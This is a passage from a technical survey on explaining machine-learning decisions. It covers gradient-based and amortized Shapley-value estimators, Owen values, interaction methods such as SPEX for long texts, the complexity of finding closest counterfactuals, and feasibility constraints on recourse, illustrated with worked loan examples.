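This depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the network is written. Its target is the Aumann–Shapley value, which applies the Shapley idea to features cut into infinitely many tiny pieces. If the pieces arrive in random order, then once a fraction t of them has arrived, every feature is about a fraction t of the way from its reference value to its actual value, so the path is a straight line.

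In the loan example, the limit stays at 0 for the first quarter of the line and then rises steadily, so income receives 50 × 3/4 = 37.5 and debt receives −10 × 3/4 = −7.5.

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley value | 35 | −5 |
| Expected gradients, one reference row | 37.5 | −7.5 |
| DeepSHAP, two nonlinear steps | 40 | −10 |
| DeepSHAP, one nonlinear step | 37.5 | −7.5 |

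All four rows add up to 30, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the differences.

The ordinary Shapley value is also an integral of a gradient, but of a different function. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Let F(t) be the average coalition value when each feature is present with probability t. At t = 0.5, F averages the four coalition values 0, 40, 0 and 30, which gives 17.5. Expected gradients instead uses the network's output for half the income and half the debt, which is 10. The two functions are the same if the model is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, as in a product of income and debt. Expected gradients then gives the exact interventional Shapley values, as it also does when the model is a sum of single-feature curves. It is less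 suitable for yes-or-no features, because the path passes through impossible values such as owning half a home, and it doesn't work on decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Training a network to output attributions

A bank that explains every decision repeats nearly the same calculation for similar applicants. An *amortized* explainer is a second network that learns to go directly from an application to its attributions, so most of the work happens once, during training. The obvious way to train it would need a large set of exact Shapley values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this with the regression that KernelSHAP solves. They train the explainer's parameters θ to minimize

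$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

where x is a random training instance and S is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. The only "label" here is v_x(S), the value of one coalition. For each instance separately, the Shapley values are the attributions that minimize the inner average. A sufficiently flexible explainer that minimizes the whole loss must therefore output Shapley values for practically every instance, even though it has never seen one.

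The proof requires the attributions to have the correct total. FastSHAP ensures this by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. One applicant in the loan table has Shapley values of 30, 30 and 10, which total 70. If the explainer gave 20, 40 and 4, the total would be 6 too low, so FastSHAP would add 2 to each value to give 22, 42 and 6. This correction never increases the squared error, which here falls from 236 to 224. On census data with 12 features, applying it both during and after training cut the sum of the absolute errors across features from 0.19 to 0.09 for a predicted probability.

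KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 coalitions per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy on three tabular datasets, and permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP is therefore about as accurate as a modest sampling run. Its accuracy is fixed after training, whereas a sampler can run longer when a decision needs a more accurate explanation.

Jethani and colleagues also explained image classifiers, dividing each image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares. With 196 features there were no exact values to compare with, so they measured how often the classifier kept its original answer as they removed the top-ranked squares (exclusion) or showed only those squares (inclusion). Low exclusion and high inclusion scores are better. These are the results for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes:

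| Method | Training | Explaining 1,000 images | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 146 min | 0.04 min | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, blank baseline | – | 1,090 min | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 73 min | 586 min | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSHAP | – | 6.0 min | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 0.9 min | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The surrogate, here a model trained on partly hidden images, also supplies FastSHAP's coalition values. The scores do not show which method comes closest to the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues ranked features by exact Shapley value in four settings, and removing the top features from this ranking did the most damage, compared with other rankings, in only one setting.

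### When training pays for itself

If training takes time T, an explanation from the learned explainer takes a and one from the old method takes b, training pays off after T/(b − a) explanations. Jethani and colleagues' times give these break-even points:

| Compared with | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, blank baseline | 1,529 images | 135 images |
| DeepSHAP | 130,000 images | 24,500 images |

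Training took almost 12 hours on CIFAR-10, which has five times as many training images. The comparison with KernelSHAP also overstates FastSHAP's advantage when a sampler could reach the same accuracy with fewer coalitions. Suppose training passes over 10,000 applications 30 times and evaluates 32 coalitions per application on each pass, for a total of 9.6 million evaluations. If a sampler needs 500 coalitions per explanation for equal accuracy, the explainer saves computation only after 19,200 explanations. The bank has to reach that number again each time it retrains its model.

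*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports similar numbers for an explainer that learns to rank image regions without computing Shapley values. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and the explainer had to process 1,190 to 19,190 images, depending on the method it replaced, before it saved time overall. Halving the number of altered images used in each training step cut these figures by more than half, with a small loss of quality.

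### Learning from noisy estimates

FastSHAP keeps querying the model throughout training. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead compute a rough estimate for each training instance once, then train the explainer on those estimates by regression. This works because regression learns to predict the average label. If each label comes from a single random order of features, income's label for the applicant in the loan table is 20 half the time and 40 the other half. The best prediction is the average, 30, which is the true value. The explainer may see only one label per applicant, but it can average over similar applicants.

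If the labels are unbiased, then

$$\text{expected error against the labels}=\text{expected error against the truth}+\text{variance of the labels}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the explainer, so minimizing the left side also minimizes the true error. Noisier labels only make training slower or require more data. Bias is worse because the explainer learns it. If every label for income is 5 points too high, the explainer's estimates for income will be 5 points too high as well. Permutation sampling, which is unbiased, gives suitable labels, and so does KernelSHAP with a large enough sample. Covert and colleagues report that the approach was often about ten times faster than estimating each explanation separately.

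Several explainers from 2026 extend the idea to other kinds of input. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain models that answer questions about images. They estimate how far each word of the question and each part of the image moves the answer towards the one the model would give without the image. Evaluating each coalition requires a full run of a large model, so they store a fixed set of coalition values for each training example and use KernelSHAP estimates as labels. Their explainer, Seq2SHAP, takes as input the model's internal state for each token (a small unit of text or image). Explaining an answer takes two runs of the model and one of the explainer. This is 187 times as fast as KernelSHAP, with little loss of accuracy.

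If each label takes as long to compute as a directly computed explanation, an explainer trained on 10,000 labels saves time overall after slightly more than 10,000 explanations, plus enough to offset the training time. If each label takes a tenth of that time, about 1,000 explanations offset the labelling. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains a text explainer on sampled Shapley values from the most stable estimator it tested.

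Reported speed-ups also depend on how the time is measured. *GRAIL* (2026) explains models of time series such as heart recordings. It uses median times because the first explanation in each run includes about 1.6 seconds of start-up. When times were averaged over 20 to 100 explanations instead, its learned explainer was 33 to 257 times as fast as the slower method. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks whose input is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point on a surface. It trains on Shapley values for grids of several resolutions, and these values approach the Aumann–Shapley value as the grid becomes finer.

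### Fewer, larger features

Grouping features reduces the number of coalitions. Aas and colleagues sorted 28 mortgage features into 12 groups, which cut the number of coalitions from 268 million to 4,096. For images, the groups are usually *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels that are present or absent together.

A group's score is not always the sum of its members' scores. The two are equal in the loan table, where debt and history receive 30 and 10 separately and 40 as one feature, because the table has only two-feature interactions. If one feature is inside the group and the other is outside, each side gets half of the interaction's points whether or not we group the features. The two differ if we restore the 30-point bonus for having all three features, which makes the full score 110. Income gets a third of the bonus when the features are separate and half when debt and history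 are grouped, so grouping raises income's score from 40 to 45.

The *Owen value* keeps a score for every feature while respecting the groups. It is a different idea from Owen's integral formula. It averages marginal contributions only over the orders in which each group's members arrive one directly after another. With debt and history grouped, that leaves four of the six orders:

| Order | I adds | D adds | H adds |
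|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, H | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| I, H, D | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| D, H, I | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| H, D, I | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| **Owen value** | **45** | **37.5** | **17.5** |
| **Shapley value** | **40** | **40** | **20** |

If we group income with debt instead, the Owen values are 37.5, 37.5 and 25. History's score ranges from 17.5 to 25 for the same model and applicant, depending on how we choose to group the features. But putting 60 features into ten groups of six reduces the number of coalitions needed from 1.2 quintillion to at most 327,680, because we only need those that consist of whole groups plus part of one more.

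Grouping therefore measures what a whole region adds instead of what each pixel adds. A region receives zero if one part adds 20 points and another removes 20. A square grid can cut an object into pieces, each of which adds little while the others are present. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues' O-Shap method uses Owen values for image regions that follow the objects. It also matters which inputs are left out of the features. When *GRAIL* counted a patient's age as a feature alongside the regions of a heart recording, age received more credit than any region.

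### Thousands of words

A long prompt is naturally grouped into documents, paragraphs and sentences. Some methods score the paragraphs first and then divide them into sentences or words. But scoring each piece separately can miss their combined effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". When each word gets a separate score, "never" and "fails" both appear positive, though either word used alone would be negative.

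SPEX looks for such interactions directly, in the Fourier basis that OddSHAP also uses. A 1,000-word text has about 10^301 possible interactions, and SPEX assumes that all but a few have coefficients near zero. It finds the large ones as follows:

1. Hide words in carefully chosen patterns, so that all the coefficients are added together in 256 bins. Since few are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
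2. Repeat the measurement after switching a chosen set of words between hidden and visible. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words, so the pattern of sign changes over many switches identifies them. Testing 1,000 words individually would take 1,000 switches. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, which needs only 55 if the interaction has at most about five words.
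3. Subtract the coefficients already found, which leaves other bins with a single large coefficient, and continue.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of bins, so a 1,000-word text takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but at ten runs a second, one explanation of this text still takes 72 minutes.

The Fourier coefficients also give Shapley values. In Kang and colleagues' convention,

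$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(S)}{|S|}$$

In the original loan table, income's own coefficient is −15 and there is no three-feature term, so its Shapley value is 30.

Kang and colleagues measure *faithfulness* by how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are hidden. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. LIME's linear formula has one term per word or sentence. The tasks are judging film reviews (Sentiment) and answering questions about one passage (DROP) or several articles (HotpotQA).

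| Task | Input size | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX's advantage over LIME shrinks for the longest reviews, and SPEX leaves almost half of the variation on DROP unexplained. It isn't needed for the shortest texts, because 14 words have only 16,384 coalitions, fewer than the 21,504 runs SPEX would use.

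SHAP's negative scores don't show that its attributions are wrong. Shapley values have to match the score when everything is present and when nothing is, whereas the test hides about half the words. In the loan table, the Shapley values of 30, 30 and 10 have a faithfulness of 0.71 when added to the starting score of 10. With a starting score of 0, the same values reach 0.90, the highest possible for any formula without interactions.

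### Ten times fewer runs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that large interactions rarely occur alone. If three words matter as a group, pairs of them usually matter too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from a large interaction left another large one more than 80 percent of the time. Boosted decision trees learn functions with this structure well because they add one split at a time. ProxySPEX therefore hides random words, trains trees to predict the model's output, and reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

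In the tests, it used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs of the model, which is 4,096 to 16,384 runs for 256 words. SPEX uses 35,328. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to be equally faithful, and was 15 to 25 percent more faithful than a linear formula. Training the trees also takes time, so the total time fell by less, by a factor of about 3 with a small language model and 5 with a larger image-and-text model. The largest application treated a classifier's 50,000 training images as the features, and used the results of 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the data.

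ProxySPEX does poorly when strong interactions have no strong subsets, as Butler and colleagues showed with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five features. ProxySPEX's trees can also give inaccurate Shapley values, as can any tree surrogate that isn't corrected. In OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues therefore use ProxySPEX only to choose the interactions for the regression.

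## Why the closest counterfactual is hard to find

We can estimate a Shapley value from a random sample because the value is an average, but a random sample will almost certainly miss the closest counterfactual, which is a single application.

With 20 features and ten possible values for each, there are 10^20 possible applications. A computer that ran the model a million times a second would take about 3 million years to try them all. But an applicant would rather change a few features than all 20. To change exactly j of n features, we choose which ones to change and give each of them one of its nine other values. The number of applications within k changes is therefore

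$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{n}{j}9^j$$

For 20 features and at most three changes, this is 180 + 15,390 + 831,060 = 846,630, which takes less than a second. The search slows down with more features, and much more with more changes:

| Features | At most three changes | Time | At most five changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 846,630 | 0.8 seconds | 948 million | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 25 million | 25 seconds | 326 billion | 4 days |
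| 100 | 118 million | 2 minutes | 4.5 trillion | 52 days |
| 1,000 | 121 billion | 34 hours | 4.9 × 10^17 | 15,400 years |

Doubling the number of features multiplies the number of combinations to check by about 8 for three changes and by about 32 for five. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for any fixed number of changes, this search takes polynomial time on every model that itself runs in polynomial time. The search becomes difficult when the closest counterfactual requires many changes. The paper also shows that, for tree ensembles and sets of rules, the number of changes probably has to stay in the exponent of the running time, because an algorithm that avoided this would contradict a standard assumption of complexity theory.

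Monotone models, in which raising a feature never lowers the outcome, allow a faster search. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, give an algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the model's *sensitivity*. For yes-or-no features, sensitivity is the largest number of features that could each, changed alone, flip the outcome of any one application. With 1,000 features, a sensitivity of 10 and a closest counterfactual five changes away, the number of model runs falls from about 10^15 to about 10^6, if we ignore constants in the exponents. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

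### Linear classifiers and single trees

Complexity results concern a yes-or-no version of the problem: is there a change of size at most k that gives the desired outcome? Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this "minimum change required" and define the size as the number of binary features that change. An algorithm that answers this question can also be used to find the size of the smallest change, by trying k = 1, then k = 2, and so on until the answer is yes.

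For a linear classifier, we can find the fewest changes needed by making the most helpful ones first. Suppose a bank adds up points and approves totals of at least 50. A rejected applicant has 20 points and could gain 25 from a higher income, 15 from lower debt, 10 from a longer credit history and 8 from a guarantor. The higher income brings the total to 45, and lower debt then brings it to 60, so the applicant needs two changes. This method works because if the k most helpful changes fall short, every other set of k changes does too.

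This method relies on every change taking the same effort. Suppose another applicant needs 25 points, and raising income takes 5 units of effort while the changes to debt and history take 2 each. Debt and history together also give 25 points and take 4 units. When effort varies, finding the combination that takes the least is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although fast methods exist when the effort values or the points are small whole numbers.

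For a decision tree, we can check every leaf that has the desired outcome and count the conditions on its path that the applicant fails. The smallest count is the number of changes in the closest counterfactual. The tree used earlier to explain TreeSHAP gives a score above 50 only for high income, low debt and a long history, so an applicant who has only the low debt needs two changes. Barceló and colleagues work from the leaves upwards and keep the smaller count at each split, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The same method works for binary decision diagrams that never test a feature twice on one path, even though merging branches can create exponentially many paths.

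Some policies approve any applicant who meets all the conditions in at least one of several sets. A rejected applicant can find the fewest changes needed for approval by counting the unmet conditions in each set and picking the set with the fewest. But an accepted applicant who asks how few changes would lead to rejection needs changes that leave at least one condition unmet in every set, and finding the smallest such group of changes is NP-hard.

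### A network that encodes 3-SAT

The proof that voting trees are hard to explain used 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying every clause in a list. The same problem works for ReLU networks. Take the clause "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes", and write yes as 1 and no as 0. The clause fails only when A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0. A single ReLU neuron detects this:

$$\max(0,\ B-A-C)$$

The neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 for the other seven combinations. Neurons for other clauses work the same way, but with different signs and sometimes a constant. We build one neuron per clause, add their outputs, and let the network approve an application only if the total is 0. The approved applications are exactly the solutions of the 3-SAT problem.

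For any rejected application, setting k to the number of features allows every change. A counterfactual then exists exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast algorithm for deciding whether one exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed counterfactual takes only one run of the network, so the problem is also in NP and therefore NP-complete, even for a network with one hidden layer.

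This construction fails with continuous features. If every feature is 0.5, every neuron outputs 0, and the network approves the application whether or not the clauses have a solution. To prevent this, the network can use two ReLU neurons per feature to add up the features' distances from 0.5, then subtract the total for failed clauses. For n features between 0 and 1, the result reaches n/2 only if every feature is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause fails.

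*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that earlier proofs for continuous inputs had mishandled such in-between values. It repaired the argument and proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The paper's proof that the problem belongs to NP uses the fact that the network is linear once we know which neurons are active, so linear programming can quickly find an input with the desired output if one exists. The search is difficult because 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 patterns of activity.

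### Tree ensembles and nearest neighbours

Counterfactuals are hard to find both for trees that vote and for trees that add their outputs, whereas Shapley values are hard to compute only for trees that vote. Counterfactuals are hard in both cases because a decision compares the sum with a threshold. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that finding them is hard by building one tree for each of m clauses. A tree adds 1 if its clause holds and subtracts m if it fails, so the sum is positive only if every clause holds. Finding any input with a positive sum is therefore NP-complete, whatever measure of distance we use.

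*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem stays NP-complete even when every tree has a small constant size. Having fewer trees does help, because we can then check every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, while a hundred such trees have about 4 × 10^180. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

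Finding a counterfactual is already hard when an application needs approval from two linear models. One model can require that the numbers chosen from a list add up to at least some target, and the other that they add up to at most the same target. Finding an approved application then means choosing numbers that add up to exactly the target, which is the NP-complete *subset sum* problem. As with logistic regression, this hardness depends on weights with many digits.

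A *nearest-neighbour* model gives an applicant the majority outcome among the k most similar past applicants. How hard it is to find the closest counterfactual depends on how we measure similarity. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves that with continuous features and Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual can be found in polynomial time for any fixed k. When k = 1, the points closer to one approved past applicant than to one rejected past applicant all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The region closer to that approved applicant than to any rejected one therefore has flat sides, and finding its nearest point to the new applicant is a standard optimization problem. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the boundaries bend and the problem becomes NP-complete. It is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features.

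### The known results, and what is missing

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey the results for different kinds of model. Their main findings for the closest counterfactual are:

| Model | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or binary decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Linear classifier | polynomial | NP-complete |
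| Monotone model | polynomial | – |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | polynomial | – |
| Nearest neighbours, absolute differences or yes-or-no features | NP-complete | – |
| Graph neural network | NP-complete | – |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The entry for monotone models cannot refer to the fewest changes, because Barceló and colleagues' 2020 proof of hardness for ReLU networks uses a monotone policy. The policy is a list of requirements, each of which an applicant can meet in either of two ways. Finding the fewest changes that meet them all is the NP-complete *vertex cover* problem.

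For example, suppose the requirements are "high income or low debt", "high income or long history" and "high income or a guarantor". An applicant with none of the four features could be approved by changing debt, history and the guarantor. Dropping any one of these changes would lead to rejection, but changing income alone would also have been enough. The polynomial-time result for monotone models applies to finding a set of changes from which none can be dropped, and such a set can be much larger than the smallest one that works.

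Finding the closest counterfactual has been proved hard for ReLU networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models with continuous inputs, so Artelt and colleagues go a little too far in describing continuous features as largely unexplored. There are no results for causal counterfactuals, in which raising someone's income also changes whatever depends on income. Few results cover plausibility constraints, although these can make the problem hard even for a linear classifier.

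The survey also calls for work on average cases. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* suggests that the ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy cases in practice.

### Why even an exponential factor is out of reach

If the closest counterfactual is too hard to find, we might accept one that is at most twice as far away. Artelt and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of this kind for ReLU networks, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no features, unless P = NP. Even a factor of 2^n, where n is the size of the model, is impossible to guarantee. The theorem uses an objective from Wachter and colleagues, which replaces the strict requirement for a desired outcome with a penalty for missing it:

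$$\big(f(x')-y\big)^2+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

Here y is the desired output and λ sets how much distance counts.

The proof again turns clauses into a network, but each failed clause now adds a large number M to the output instead of 1. The desired output is 0 and λ is 1. Suppose there are 60 features and distance is the number of features changed. An application that satisfies every clause has no penalty, so its total is at most 60. Any other application has a total of at least M². If M is 246, M² is 60,516, more than 1,000 times 60. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the best total would therefore return a solution to the clauses whenever one existed, and so would solve 3-SAT.

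Raising M to 7,747 is enough to rule out a factor of a million. Each additional digit in M multiplies the factor ruled out by a hundred, so the theorem can rule out exponential factors with a network of reasonable size.

The huge factor therefore comes almost entirely from the penalty for missing the desired output, not from distance. With 60 features, any valid counterfactual changes at most 60 times as many features as the one with the fewest changes. The theorem mainly restates how hard it is to find a valid counterfactual at all.

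Finding the closest counterfactual can be hard even when a valid one is obvious. In the vertex cover policy, an applicant who changes every feature to "yes" always qualifies, but finding the fewest changes is NP-hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that even approximating the smallest change is hard in such cases. They use a policy in which each change meets several requirements and the applicant must meet them all, so making every change always works. Yet for a network of n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than the natural logarithm of n, which is about 7 for 1,000 neurons, unless P = NP. The result also holds for continuous features, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes.

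### When past data already contain an answer

A bank can usually run its model quickly on thousands of past applications. Any application that the model approves is a valid counterfactual for every rejected applicant, though some of the changes it requires may be impossible for a particular person. The exponential theorem therefore has little relevance to the bank's problem, because its proof depends on models for which nobody can find an approved application.

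The nearest approved row also limits how far we have to search. If it differs from the applicant in three of 20 features, we only have to rule out changes to one or two features. With ten values per feature, that takes 15,570 model runs. If it differs in eight, ruling out changes to seven or fewer takes about 392 billion runs, or four and a half days at a million runs per second.

For a nearest-neighbour model with k = 1, the nearest approved row is at most twice as far from a rejected applicant as the closest counterfactual is, provided the applicant's own row is in the data. The model approves the counterfactual only if some approved row is at least as close to it as the applicant's row is. Going from the applicant to the counterfactual and then to that approved row therefore takes at most twice the distance to the counterfactual. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Artelt and colleagues,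 because their construction sets k to the number of clauses.

For other models, we can improve on a past row by restoring the applicant's own values one at a time, as long as the model still approves the result. The changes that remain depend on the order in which we restore the values. In the example with four features, suppose the past row has all of them and the applicant has none. If we restore income first, we end up with changes to debt, history and the guarantor, whereas restoring it last leaves a change to income alone.

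### A good counterfactual or the best one

Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties, instead of the best one, in many applications. They note that heuristics often stop at a local minimum, as in the example above, but that the resulting explanations are often still useful. The closest counterfactual also depends on the weights in the distance function, so one that is 5 percent farther away may be just as good.

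That argument is weaker when the difference is large. An applicant who pays off a debt, builds up a credit history and finds a guarantor has good reason to complain if a higher income would have been enough. Inexact searches can also distort comparisons. If a regulator finds that one group of applicants has to make more changes than another, the cause may be the search method rather than the bank's model. A heuristic also cannot show that a decision would stay the same despite any two errors in the application, because failing to find a small change doesn't prove that none exists.

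Artelt and colleagues conclude that some types of model are unsuitable for applications that need exact explanations. A bank with such an application could use a linear classifier, a single tree or a small number of trees. It could also keep a model that is harder to explain and use a solver, which may be fast on that model despite the worst-case results. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) uses a solver to test whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, and halves the range of possible distances after each test. If distances run from 0 to 1, ten tests determine the smallest distance to within 0.001.

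## Plausibility and feasibility constraints on counterfactuals

An exact solver can still return useless advice, because the closest approved application may describe someone the applicant can never become. In *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, Asemota and Hooker (2024) ran an unconstrained search on the Adult Income data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. One person predicted to earn less was a 33-year-old Black woman who had never married. The top suggestion made her 38, white, married and a husband, and the next made her a 39-year-old wife from Scotland. Of all the suggestions, 84 percent changed a feature that Asemota and Hooker count as immutable, such as nationality or marital status.

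Other counterfactuals recommend changes that some people could make, but that the person receiving the advice realistically could not. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of telling a severely disabled life-insurance applicant to do more sport and telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary.

Simple restrictions on how features can change don't prevent all impossible advice. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) tested two popular counterfactual methods on three lending datasets. Both methods can hold a feature fixed or let it move in only one direction. Depending on the method, model and dataset, between 2 and 58 percent of rejected people still received advice that nobody could follow.

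### Plausible, feasible and other names

Doubling the mortgage applicant's salary is plausible, because people with the higher salary exist, but it isn't feasible for the applicant. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) makes the same distinction and notes that optimization researchers use "feasibility" for both kinds of constraint.

Other papers use the words differently. Asemota and Hooker call a counterfactual "plausible" if it doesn't change ethnicity or lower age, and "achievable" if the particular person could reach it. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) measures plausibility as the share of counterfactuals that obey all its rules, including rules about how far a person can move from their current state. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) requires a feasible counterfactual to also receive the desired outcome. Plausibility scores from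 different papers are therefore often not comparable.

### Writing the constraints down

Kothari and colleagues list the common types of constraint with equations that a solver can use. In slightly adapted notation, a is the change in a feature and x′ is its new value:

| Type | Example | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The number of dependants stays the same | $a=0$ |
| One-way change | Age can't fall | $a\ge 0$ |
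| Range | An applicant has 0 to 10 accounts | $x'\in\{0,1,\dots,10\}$ |
| Linked categories | An applicant is either married or single | $x'_{\text{married}}+x'_{\text{single}}=1$ |
| If–then rule | Without a job, weekly working hours are zero | $x'_{\text{hours}}\le 168\,x'_{\text{employed}}$ |
| Linked changes | Living longer at an address also means being older | $a_{\text{residence}}\le a_{\text{age}}$ |

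Fixed features, one-way changes and ranges each concern a single feature, so a search can enforce them by limiting that feature's values. Linked features and if–then rules involve several features, so the search has to check those features together. Leaving out these joint constraints can make approval look much easier to reach. For a logistic regression on home-equity loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, about 99 percent of rejected people seemed to have a route to approval when the search enforced only one-way changes and whole numbers. When it enforced all the constraints, 78 percent had one.

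Schleich, Zhang and colleagues designed a small language called PLAF for writing such constraints in their GeCo system. In PLAF, `x` is the applicant's current record and `x_cf` the altered one. Their example has four statements:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `GROUP education, income` | Education and income may take only pairs of values that occur together in the database |
| `PLAF x_cf.gender = x.gender` | Gender stays the same |
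| `PLAF x_cf.age >= x.age` | Age can't fall |
| `PLAF IF x_cf.education > x.education THEN x_cf.age > x.age+4` | A higher degree requires age to rise by more than four years |

If ages are whole numbers, a 30-year-old who gains a degree must be at least 35 in the counterfactual. This rule stops the search from recommending a doctorate within a month, but it is too strict for a one-year master's course.

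Grouping can also exclude plausible combinations. Suppose the database contains people with a bachelor's degree earning £30,000 or £45,000, and people with a master's earning £50,000. Grouping education with income reduces the six possible pairs to the three in the database. This removes the unlikely pair of a master's and £30,000, but also the ordinary pair of a master's and £45,000.

PLAF's groups can't overlap, and its rules can't form a loop. In the example, the new education level affects the minimum age, so no other rule may make education depend on the new age. Schleich, Zhang and colleagues argue that an analyst can still express the same constraints under these restrictions, but may have to write them differently.

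A counterfactual search can also enforce constraints through penalties. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) links features by linear equations or conditional probabilities, which experts can write or an algorithm can learn from data. A combination of feature values with probability zero, such as male and pregnant, adds a penalty to the search's objective.

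All these constraints apply only to the features they name. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) points out that an immutable feature may have proxies that can change. It also warns that a model's owner could deliberately steer explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change.

### People with no route to approval

Strict constraints can leave an applicant with no counterfactual. To find such cases, Kothari and colleagues compute the *reachable set*, which contains every record that a person could reach under the constraints. A solver finds one permitted change, adds the resulting record to the set, excludes that change and repeats until no permitted changes remain. If the model rejects every record in the set, no permitted change can get the applicant approved.

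The set of reachable records can be very large, but groups of features with no constraints between them can be handled separately. If three independent groups have 4, 6 and 10 reachable combinations, storing those 20 combinations is enough to generate all 240 reachable records. The set doesn't depend on the model, so a bank can reuse it to check any number of models.

The table shows the share of rejected people with no route to approval, after Kothari and colleagues divided continuous features into ranges.

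| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, the two tree ensembles were about equally accurate, so a bank could choose XGBoost and leave fewer people with no feasible way to change the model's decision. The true number of such people is probably higher for every model, because these constraints rule out only changes that are impossible for everybody.

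A search that finds no counterfactual does not prove that none exists. DiCE, one of the two methods tested, found no counterfactual for 42.7 percent of the people rejected by XGBoost on the FICO data, but about half of the people in that group did have a route to approval.

Past data can sometimes show, without running the model, that an applicant has a route to approval. Suppose 1,000 people in the data repaid their loans, and 50 of them have records that the applicant could reach. A model that wrongly rejects fewer than 5 percent of the 1,000 rejects fewer than 50 people, so it must approve at least one of those 50 records.

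### Using data instead of rules

Nobody can write a rule for every implausible combination of features, so many methods treat a counterfactual as plausible if it resembles real data. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest real data points. Another is the *local outlier factor* (LOF), which divides the average density around a point's nearest neighbours by the density around the point itself. An ordinary point scores about 1, while a point scores about 3 if the density around it is a third of the average around its neighbours.

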